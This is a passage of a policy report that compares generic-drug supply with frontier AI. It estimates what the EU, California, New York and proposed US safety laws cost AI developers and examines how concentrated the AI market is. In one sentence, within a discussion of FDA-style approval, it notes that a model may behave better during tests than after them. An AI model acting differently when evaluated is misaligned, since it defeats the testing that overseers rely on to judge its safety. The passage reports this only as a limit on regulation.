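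The Act has not yet affected any purchases, so its effects can't be evaluated. Its aims may also conflict. It rewards suppliers in proportion to how much of their medicine and its ingredients they make in the EU. If four of a drug's five makers use Asian ingredients and one uses European ones, a strong preference for European production would send more orders to that one maker. This would reduce the risk from a trade dispute but make supply depend more on a single plant. Joint buying carries a similar risk, since one large contract can replace several small ones that different suppliers might have won.

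### Which remedies reduce dependence on one supplier

Several of these remedies could make supply more reliable without giving buyers another source, so the two effects need separate evidence. No study has shown that any of them increases the number of independent plants that make a drug. The table starts with the remedies that have the best evidence of making shortages fewer or milder.

| Remedy | Best evidence on shortages | Likely effect on dependence on one supplier |
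|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Real price differences in France and the American payment cut | Lower, if the price rise lasts long enough for makers to enter |
| Stocks | Simple arithmetic and long use in Finland | None, but they give buyers time to find another source |
| Fines for failing to supply | Simulation | Could be higher, because small makers may leave |
| Long purchase commitments | Growth of Civica, with no comparison group | Lower, if the contract pays for a separate plant |
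| Tenders with several winners | None yet | Lower, if the winners use separate plants |
| Quality ratings | Pilots that did not measure shortages | Unclear |
| Subsidies for domestic plants | Simulation, with more unmet demand | Could be higher |

Long commitments and split tenders are the remedies most likely to provide a second source, but they have some of the weakest evidence. That is a reason to test them rather than to prefer fines, because the large simulated benefit of fines comes from a model in which makers cannot leave the market. Wosińska warned in 2024 that governments risk paying for expensive fixes that do little if they ignore the different causes of shortages. Fines and ratings suit a drug with several makers, some of them careless. If a drug has only one maker and that maker is careful, someone needs to pay for another plant.

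Researchers could get better evidence fairly easily from Germany, where the rule on split tenders covers antibiotics but not most other generics. They could compare how shortages and the number of separate plants changed in the two groups after 2023. They would need to identify the factory that made each drug, as Galdin did for American injectables.

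## What safety rules cost a frontier developer

The statutes that cover frontier developers in December 2026 mostly require documents, tests and incident reports, and none requires a developer to wait for approval before releasing a model. They therefore resemble the yearly fees on generic drug makers more than the approval rule that removed old drugs from the market. The first question is how large compliance costs are relative to a developer's other spending.

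### What the laws require and whom they cover

The laws identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, a rough measure of capability.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Other duties apply to general-purpose models more widely, such as providing technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. Both sets of duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to issue fines since August 2026.

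Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, they write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, have outside evaluators test the model. Smaller companies may follow simplified versions of these steps.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) lists its main parts as published safety documents, incident reports to the state's emergency office, and protection for whistleblowers. The law covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report with every new model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state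 a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

| Law | Training operations | Revenue line | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
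| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million for the heavier duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million for the heavier duties | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, while a run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ costs about $14 million. The European law therefore applies to much smaller developers than the American ones do, and it has no revenue threshold to exempt them.

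The price of a run also falls over time. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, the $140 million run costs $48 million three years later, and a rule written for the largest developers starts to cover mid-sized firms. Legislators can fix this, but they have to remember to raise the threshold.

The federal government is already going beyond the statutes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. It also describes the Trump administration's current approach as licensing in all but name.

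### Two cost figures that measure something else

People who argue that AI rules are expensive often quote two numbers, 17% of development cost and €400,000, but neither relates to frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) both give them as estimates of what the EU AI Act costs, though Marino and Lane say the €400,000 applies to "some types of AI systems".

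Both go back to a 2021 study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, carried out with two consultancies for the European Commission. It estimated the cost of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The estimate covered five requirements and assumed a system that cost €170,000 to develop and a company that met none of the requirements already. The most expensive were accuracy and robustness, at €10,733, and human oversight, at €7,764. The total was €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

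The €400,000 apparently comes from a different part of the same study. A high-risk supplier needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for developing and checking its products. The study estimated that setting one up from nothing costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs about €71,000 a year. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance is about €400,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, popularised the number as the cost to a small business.

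Laurer, Renda and Yeung of CEPS objected the same year, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, that the figures covered only high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15% of all AI applications. The 17% was also an upper limit, because many companies already test and document their products. Marino and Lane credit the 17% to a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues, so the figure seems to have stayed in use despite the correction.

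The 17% figure can't simply be applied to a frontier developer. A developer that spends $3.3 billion a year on AI would spend about $560 million on compliance at that rate, enough to employ more than 1,100 compliance staff at $500,000 each, and writing a safety framework does not take that many people. The €400,000 figure is surely too low, at about a hundredth of one per cent of the same budget.

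### A rough ratio for a leader and for a smaller firm

No government seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU code costs a frontier developer, and developers don't report what they spend on compliance. The best substitute is to guess high and see whether even that cost comes close to being large enough to matter.

One of the bills before Congress gives figures for the other half of the ratio, spending on AI development. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months and had revenue above $50 million, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A "very large" developer had spent at least $10 billion over the same period and had revenue above $5 billion. Developers at these spending thresholds therefore average about $333 million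 and $3.3 billion a year.

The compliance figures below are invented and meant to be on the high side. They cover safety frameworks, model reports, incident reporting, a yearly audit and outside evaluations.

| Yearly cost | Leading laboratory | Firm just inside the "large" group |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff at $500,000 each | $20 million (40 people) | $4 million (8 people) |
| Outside audit | $5 million | $1 million |
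| Outside evaluation of new models | $10 million (5 models) | $1 million (1 model) |
| Computing for the tests | $15 million | $1 million |
| Total | $50 million | $7 million |
| AI development spending | $3.3 billion | $333 million |
| Compliance as a share | 1.5% | 2.1% |

The share is even smaller for the actual leaders. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate, $50 million is less than 0.4% of a year's R&D spending, which has probably risen since.

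If the regulator expected the same 40 staff and the same five-model testing programme from every firm, the $50 million would be 15% of the smaller firm's budget. Its disadvantage therefore depends mostly on how much the rules reduce the duties of smaller firms, and much less on how demanding they are for the largest. The same was true of the first generic drug fees.

Compliance could be a heavy burden for a company whose biggest training run just passes the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If that run costs $14 million and the company's total yearly spending, including staff and failed experiments, is four times that, a $7 million compliance bill would be 12.5% of its budget. Such a company might decide not to train the model, or to stay just under the threshold. The code's simplified route for small companies is meant for companies like this, but nobody has published figures on how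 much it saves them.

It can be easy for a developer to stay under a compute threshold. Yew and colleagues catalogue ways firms might follow the letter of the AI Act while avoiding its purpose, and they cite work that calls compute thresholds a proxy that developers can game. They compare this with Chrysler, which designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck. A developer could train an equally capable model below the threshold by using better data and less compute, which would harm safety more than competition.

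The American revenue threshold gives developers less incentive to stay below it. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million takes on perhaps $7 million in new costs, or 1.4% of its revenue, and hardly any developer would turn away customers to avoid that. Below the threshold, a developer in California must still provide a report with each model and promptly disclose incidents. If one employee can handle this, the yearly cost is about 0.4% of the cost of a $140 million training run.

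The true figures are lower still, for two reasons. First, the leading laboratories tested their models and published safety policies before any law required it, so the only added cost is that of anything further a rule requires. Laurer and colleagues made the same point about high-risk systems. Second, the laws overlap. A framework written for California should need only light editing for New York, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office names an Illinois statute, SB 315, as closely related to both states' laws. Marino and Lane worry that complying with many countries' rules at once multiplies the cost for a developer selling worldwide, which is a fair concern where the rules differ.

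However, compliance also takes the time of senior researchers, who are scarce. A safety report that delays a team of 50 for two weeks costs far more than the salaries of the people who write it. Outsiders can't measure this cost, and companies that dislike a rule have a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

Even if the true costs are five times the guesses in the table, a leading laboratory would spend less than 8% of its minimum development budget on compliance. In the entry model, a cost of that size, $250 million, would not have removed any of the four developers. The current transparency laws are therefore very unlikely to cause concentration among the leaders, but they could plausibly reduce the number of developers in the tier below, especially in Europe.

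### When a developer has to wait for permission

An approval regime also costs a developer sales, because it can't sell the model while it waits for approval and might never be allowed to. For a sense of scale, each of the four developers in the entry model's invented AI market earns $3.6 billion a year before fixed costs, or $300 million a month, and keeps a profit of $600 million a year.

Suppose a developer releases three models a year and each one waits a month for approval. If the old model earns $225 million in that month and the new one would have earned $300 million, the wait costs $75 million per release, or $225 million a year. Suppose the authority also refuses one model in ten, wasting the money spent on training it. If the developer spends $3 billion a year on training, the expected loss is $300 million a year.

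| Yearly cost to each developer | Amount |
|---|---|
| Documents, tests and audits | $50 million |
| One month's wait for each of three models | $225 million |
| One refusal in ten | $300 million |
| Total | $575 million |

This takes nearly all of the $600 million profit. If the authority refused 12% of models instead of 10%, one of the four developers would have to leave. The example is harsh, since a developer could usually fix a refused model and apply again, and some customers would buy a month later. But paperwork is less than a tenth of the total cost, so any estimate of an approval regime's cost that includes only documents and audits will miss most of it.

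Waiting also hurts newcomers more. The established developer in the example loses only $75 million a month because it keeps selling its old model, while a newcomer with the same prospects but nothing else to sell loses the full $300 million.

How long a developer waits for approval depends on the regulator's staffing as much as on the law. A frontier model held in a backlog like the FDA's for generic drugs in 2012 would be obsolete long before its release.

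*The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, from the think tank R Street Institute, made a similar objection during the first wave of licensing proposals in 2023. It points out that developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before anyone finished them. It also predicts that developers would move to other countries. The point about updates is strong if every change needs a new sign-off but much weaker if only a big new training run does, so a lot depends on how the law defines a new model.

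### Whether the FDA's methods would fit AI

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation in *An FDA for AI* (2024) as required testing combined with a veto. A firm must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. Testing and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator can set standards for testing because a firm needs the results to get approval, and a firm that will need approval for its next product has a reason to behave well with its current one.

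They also argue that the main cost of such a regime is the experiments before the decision, not the decision itself. That fits medicines, where trials take years and cost far more than the application, but it may not fit AI so well. Tests on a finished model take days or weeks, and a few weeks of lost sales can cost more than the tests.

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that let approval work for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

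| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule, which stays the same | A model that others can fine-tune or connect to new tools |
| Known firms | Sponsors register with the regulator | Leading developers are well known, but many other firms adapt and deploy their models |
| Risks that tests can measure | Known harms, such as liver damage, in large samples | Possible disasters with no record to estimate from |
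| Visible testing | Trials involve hospitals and outside scientists | Developers test in private |
| Visible development | Hard to sell an unapproved drug widely | Large training runs show up at data centres, smaller ones may not |
| A manageable number of firms | Few firms for each disease | Few at present |

Carpenter and Ezell consider two gaps the most serious. A regulator would struggle to enforce testing and catch unapproved development. There are also no well-established warning signs of a catastrophe, so the regulator would lack the large samples and familiar harms that drug reviewers rely on. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better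 during a test than afterwards.

The last row of the table matters most for concentration. Carpenter and Ezell suggest, though they admit they have no proof, that approval regulation may be feasible only in an industry with few firms. A regulator can watch five developers but not five hundred. If so, anyone who later found strict licensing alongside few developers could easily conclude that licensing had caused the concentration, when concentration might have made the licensing possible. A regulator might also come to prefer an industry small enough to supervise, even if the law's writers never intended it.

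Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. The FDA started in 1906 with the power to remove bad drugs but no veto over new ones. It gained a veto in the 1930s, and Congress added proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could learn what to test AI for in the same way, by starting with lighter rules. They also note that European drug regulators, who used to be more lenient than the FDA, moved towards its standards, and the FDA did not lower its standards to match theirs. This counts somewhat against the prediction that developers will move to the laxest country, although a data centre is easier to move than a clinical trial network. They acknowledge that learning slowly has a risk, because the worst AI disasters might leave no chance to learn from them.

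The AI Now Institute, a research group that is generally critical of big technology companies, views the FDA more favourably. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes approval before sale as potentially the most powerful point at which a regulator can act, because a drug company that fails to satisfy the FDA cannot sell its drug. Technology companies, by contrast, often treat fines as a routine expense. The figures above support this, since a violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, while the leading laboratory in the example spends $50 million a year on its safety programme. Europe's fine of 3% of turnover is harder to absorb.

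AI Now also argues that the FDA's approval requirements created much of what the public now knows about how medicines work, and that AI developers have little reason to produce such knowledge on their own. It wants regulators to ask whether an AI system delivers its promised benefits as well as whether it is safe. This would require another round of testing, with its own costs, so a more ambitious regime would probably also burden small firms more than large ones.

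Yet AI Now does not recommend an FDA for frontier models. It thinks the approach suits finished applications, which can be tested for a stated purpose, better than the general models underneath them. For general models, it suggests looking at how regulators treat systemic risk in finance, and asks at minimum for thorough documentation. It also calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition, and warns that an agency funded by industry fees may end up answering to the industry. So even AI Now, which views the FDA more favourably, accepts the main point about concentration. The disagreement is over whether the safety and knowledge gained justify the loss of competition.

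Requiring approval for applications instead of models would shift the burden to different firms. Thousands of small companies build products on other developers' models, and a fixed approval cost could drive many of them out of the market while leaving the few model developers unaffected.

Britain has considered a looser design. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI through broad principles. Firms could meet each principle in whatever way is cheapest for them, which should help small developers. But they would have to guess what will satisfy the regulator, and large firms can afford better lawyers to advise them.

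### The three bills before Congress

Three bills in Congress, none of which has become law, would go further than the state laws. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Don Beyer, with one Republican backer |
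| Status | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Discussion draft |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Likely largest cost | Audits and emergency orders | Waiting | Liability and limits on growth |

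The FRONTIER Act is the lightest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version placed more duties on larger developers. Any developer past 10²⁶ operations had to publish reports on its models and report incidents. "Large" developers also had to publish a framework, register and undergo a yearly audit, and "very large" ones had to retain an outside verification organisation for continuous assessment as well. Rep. Obernolte's office argued in a statement that tying the duties to research spending would spare smaller innovators. The design spares them better than the European one does, and the July version also let officials raise the thresholds by rule as computing got cheaper.

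Its emergency power could be the largest cost to a developer. Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, with renewal only on new findings. In the example above, a 45-day suspension of a developer's only product would cost about $450 million, nine times the developer's yearly compliance cost. The chance of an order is presumably small, but a customer choosing a supplier may care more about that risk than about any audit.

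The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, sparing developers from meeting several versions of the same duty. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so a developer could face federal rules on top of California's and New York's.

The arithmetic on waiting applies directly to the MONITOR Act. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the bill as oversight of the most dangerous AI development. The bill relies on independent organisations for verification, so the wait would depend on how many are qualified. If only two or three can evaluate a frontier model and every developer must use them, they become a bottleneck for the whole industry. Big developers could book them months ahead, and newcomers would have to wait. The July FRONTIER Act at least directed GAO to report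 annually on this market.

Hashim and colleagues regard the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, which could delay research as well as sales. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The expected cost of liability grows with use, so it is less like a fixed cost and should not by itself favour large firms. But a small developer may be unable to pay a large claim or buy insurance against one, and its customers and investors will know that.

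The bill would also let the government limit how fast developers' capabilities, or the resources they put into new models, may grow. Unlike the other burdens in this section, such a limit might reduce concentration, because it would hold back the leaders first and developers a few months behind could use the time to catch up. But capping every firm's growth at the same percentage would preserve the existing order, because a laggard could never grow faster than the leader. The draft leaves the type of limit to officials.

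The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months. A developer that releases a model every four months would release at least four more before then.

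## How concentrated frontier AI is, and why

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest AI models on sale in late 2026. The average generic injectable drug also has about three suppliers. Current safety laws cost these AI companies very little compared with their development budgets, so something else probably explains why there are only three.

### Who supplies the strongest models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model now shares the top of the index with Anthropic's.

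Google is third. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, three points behind the leaders at the time (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Google was less than three months behind. The gap grew to about seven months when Fable 5.2 came out a few weeks later. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which made a small gain on a separate index run by Artificial Analysis (2026).

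The ranking also depends on the task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a set of professional tasks but found it bad at software engineering. A customer with one demanding use may therefore have fewer than three good choices.

Data on market shares are much patchier. In 2023 ChatGPT took 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft products that ran on OpenAI's models took another 30%, and Google took 7%, according to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). If we count ChatGPT and those Microsoft products as one supplier, the HHI was at least 4,810, close to the 5,000 of a market with two equal firms.

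There seems to be no equally complete table for 2026, but OpenAI has lost that lead. In March its annualised revenue had just passed $25 billion and Anthropic was catching up, according to a news report cited in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026). By August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and called the two companies a duopoly, which suggests that revenue is more concentrated than capability.

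Revenue also understates the use of cheap models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks' relative size, because OpenAI's volume had probably grown since March and the API figure leaves out ChatGPT.

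### How far behind the open-weight models are

Because open-weight models outlast any trouble at their developers, the gap between them and closed models shows how good a fallback buyers have.

Several groups have measured this gap by estimating how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open-weight one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for individual models, and Epoch AI used its own index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking skills. So did Britain's AI Safety Institute, whose results Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared tests with public questions to tests with secret ones.

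| Comparison | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| Ergo (Amazon, US), December 2026 | 6 | Raschka |
| General ability, average for early 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking skills, August 2026 | 4–7 | Semafor |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6–7 | Barry |
| Nine public tests | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Eight private tests | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |

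Four months is a fair estimate of the gap in general ability, but customers may notice a bigger one. Public questions can end up in training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well a model will handle a company's own problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The open-weight models closest to the frontier are Chinese: Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek's models. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. A Mozilla report also found Chinese models drastically cheaper to use, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

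Mistral, in Paris, is Europe's main supplier of open weights. Korinek and Vipra ranked developers in February 2024 by their score on a test of general knowledge. Mistral came third, well behind OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic came sixth. That ranking was evidently a poor guide to who would lead two years later.

### Why so few companies reach the frontier

Korinek and Vipra argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards concentration because of its costs. Training GPT-4 cost about $100 million in 2022, and Google's first Gemini cost around $630 million the next year, about three quarters of it for computing. Training costs had roughly tripled each year for 15 years, and on that trend a leading run would have cost about $6 billion in 2025. Goldstein and Salib quote guesses for GPT-5 nearer $1 billion, so the cost of a single run may have grown more slowly than Korinek and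 Vipra feared.

A large developer can also spread its training cost over more users, which is an economy of scale. If training costs $3 billion a year, that is $30 per user with 100 million users and $3 per user with a billion. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, check code and give health advice, and adapting it to a new use costs much less than training it. A drug plant can make many products too, but its owner needs a separate approval for each.

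Computing, data and talent are also scarce, according to INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarises later work by Korinek and Vipra. Few researchers can build a frontier model, and companies that hired them and reserved chips early left fewer of both for everyone else. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers have still come within months of the frontier, so a shortage of chips seems to make it harder to lead than to follow.

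Distribution also helps the leaders. More than two fifths of 2023 spending on OpenAI's models went through Microsoft's products, which businesses already used. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in Anthropic. Alphabet therefore owns one of the three frontier developers and has had a stake in another, so the three are not fully independent of each other.

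INET also warns of a feedback loop in which the best AI speeds up the development of the next model, widening one developer's lead over the rest. Fable 5.2 scored above trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point. If the loop is strong, it could concentrate the market far more than any compliance cost.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Some legal scholars think AI may be one, because training is expensive, answering queries is cheap, and more users provide more data to improve the next model. Goldstein and Salib reject this view in a *Minnesota Law Review* essay.

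They argue that training costs are modest for a market this large. In their example, a firm spends $1 billion on training a model and $5 billion on running it, and earns over $10 billion. If two firms split those customers and each trained its own model, the total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, still less than the revenue.

However, staying at the frontier takes much more than one training run. OpenAI's reported research and development spending in the first half of 2025 was about half the revenue it expected for the whole year. At that rate, this fixed cost alone would use up the year's revenue, leaving nothing to cover the cost of answering requests. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose money and attribute the losses to investment in research and growth. But a developer that stopped investing would soon fall behind, so the spending is hard to treat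 as optional.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can catch up cheaply, citing an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. GPT-4 finished training in summer 2022 at a cost of $100 million. More than two years later, DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million. That roughly fits the trend, which predicts about $9 million after 28 months.

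But on the same trend, waiting six months saves only about 40%, so a follower that close behind has to save money in other ways too. It can, for example, settle for a slightly weaker model, which takes far less computing because capability rises slowly as computing increases. The $5 million also leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible, although OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 leaves out research too.

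Their case against network effects is stronger. Developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, and a company can build such problems without many users. Customers also differ in what they want, so some will pay for two models. And two start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, overtook Google, a richer incumbent that had invented the design behind today's language models in 2017.

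Falling prices are harder to interpret. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its best public model in early 2025 and $1.25 for a better one that August. Goldstein and Salib read this as a sign of healthy competition. But INET reports that some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs in 2024. Companies that compete prices down to running costs cannot pay for training, so a price war can come just before some of them leave the market. Whether several developers survive depends a lot on whether their models stay different enough for each to charge more than its running costs.

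So far the record favors Goldstein and Salib. The number of leaders has not shrunk since 2024, and one of the smaller companies has reached the top. Korinek and Vipra also expected intense competition behind the frontier, so the two sides mostly disagree about the best models. But Goldstein and Salib focus on prices, quality and innovation, and they think a little market power may help pay for research. Three companies can compete hard and offer low prices, yet still be unable to take on a quarter of the market's customers at short notice.

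### Whether the small number came before the rules

If safety rules had concentrated frontier AI, the number of leading developers should have fallen after the EU's safety duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026.

| Date | Developers at the frontier | Safety duties in force in the EU or California |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI, Google | None |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, perhaps xAI | EU and California |
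| November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | EU and California, with EU fines possible |

The first row comes from Korinek and Vipra, the second from Goldstein and Salib, and the third from Epoch's scores. These sources used different tests, so the difference between counts of three and four leaders means little. There were only two leaders 18 months before the first of these duties, so the duties cannot have caused the small number of leaders. INET counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4 in October 2024, but GPT-4 was 19 months old by then, so the count shows that there were many followers, not many leaders.

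Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. This is closer to an approval regime than anything in the EU or California statutes, yet at least four Chinese developers make strong open-weight models. Requiring permission did not by itself leave China with one or two developers. But the assessment is largely about political content, so it is weak evidence of what a demanding safety test would do.

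The clearest exit also came before the rules. Inflection, an American company ranked fourth in Korinek and Vipra's table, stopped competing in March 2024 after Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. New suppliers have kept appearing since the duties began. Amazon's Ergo is six months behind the frontier, and Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released a small open-weight model in November 2026.

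Companies have sometimes blamed European rules when they withheld products. In June 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The next month Meta said it would not release its next Llama model that could handle images in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute was over data protection, yet it still planned to release the model in Britain, whose data protection law is almost the same. Meta said British regulators were more predictable. That may be true, but both companies were also in wider disputes with the EU and had reason to make its rules look bad for consumers.

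Neither case involved a safety rule. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 seems to be the only case since August 2025 in which a frontier developer publicly blamed a safety duty for withholding a model or leaving the market. This is only weak evidence that the rules are harmless, because they are new and a company that drops a plan to enter the market has no reason to announce it.

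### How AI supply differs from generic drugs

Low revenue is the biggest problem in generic drugs, and frontier AI doesn't have it. Half of generic markets are worth less than $10 million a year, while Anthropic takes in more than that every two hours at its August rate. A frontier developer can afford maintenance, spare staff and compliance, although it may choose to spend the money on a bigger training run instead.

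AI buyers can also learn more about what they are buying than hospitals can. Public tests compare models within days of release, while a hospital often cannot find out which factory made its drugs. But Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight of these tests in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. The tests also measure ability rather than how often a service fails or how carefully its developer guards against misuse, so AI buyers may not know much more about reliability than hospitals do.

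Replacing a missing drug maker can take years. An AI developer can copy its model onto more machines as soon as it has them, but the machines are hard to find. If a developer with 40% of all usage stopped, the others would need to raise their output by two thirds to replace it. Epoch AI reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Rivals would therefore probably have to limit use or raise prices.

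Additions to computing capacity double every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If total capacity grows at the same rate, it takes more than six months to grow by two thirds. That is fast compared with building a sterile drug plant, but still a long wait for a customer whose service has just stopped.

If a developer withdraws a model while its data centres still work, the chips that ran it become free and could run rival or open-weight models, although contracts and differences between chips would slow the handover. A drug factory that has failed an inspection cannot be reused this way. If a data centre fails instead, its chips are lost along with the service.

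### Shared chips and clouds

Several AI suppliers can also fail together because they depend on the same companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says customers can buy that model through both Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, which protects them if one cloud fails. But Amazon's cloud also sells other developers' models, so a customer who buys models from two developers there still depends on one cloud.

If AI developers rely on the same cloud provider, even a small risk of a cloud failure can account for most of the chance of losing them all, as with drug makers that share an ingredient factory. If three developers each have an independent 5% chance of a long interruption in a year, adding a 1% chance of a cloud failure that stops them all raises the chance of losing all three from about one in 8,000 to about one in 100.

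Chips are even more concentrated than models. In early 2024 Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which gives an HHI above 9,600. Google's own chips now offer an alternative. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next. However, Nvidia and Google both rely on the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, to make their most advanced chips.

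A halt in chip production would hurt AI more slowly than a missing ingredient hurts a drug maker, because existing chips would keep working. Customers would keep their service but wait longer for more capacity, so concentration among chip makers is mainly a risk to growth. Concentration among cloud providers is a risk to daily service, because a cloud failure can interrupt it within minutes, although engineers can often repair the failure within hours.

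### What it costs to switch

A second supplier helps only if customers can switch to it. Hospitals change drug makers for small savings, partly because approved copies of a drug are interchangeable, but AI models are not. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) lists what ties a business to its AI supplier: workflows, collections of tested instructions, software built around the model, and methods for adapting the model to the company's own data. INET adds that people get used to one system.

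Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model, and moving to another would take $150,000 of staff time. A rival that is 10% cheaper would save the company $100,000 a year, so the move would take 18 months to pay off. By then both developers will have released several new models, and the price advantage may be gone. Staying with the same developer is sensible in an ordinary year, but it leaves the company unprepared if that developer stops supplying the model.

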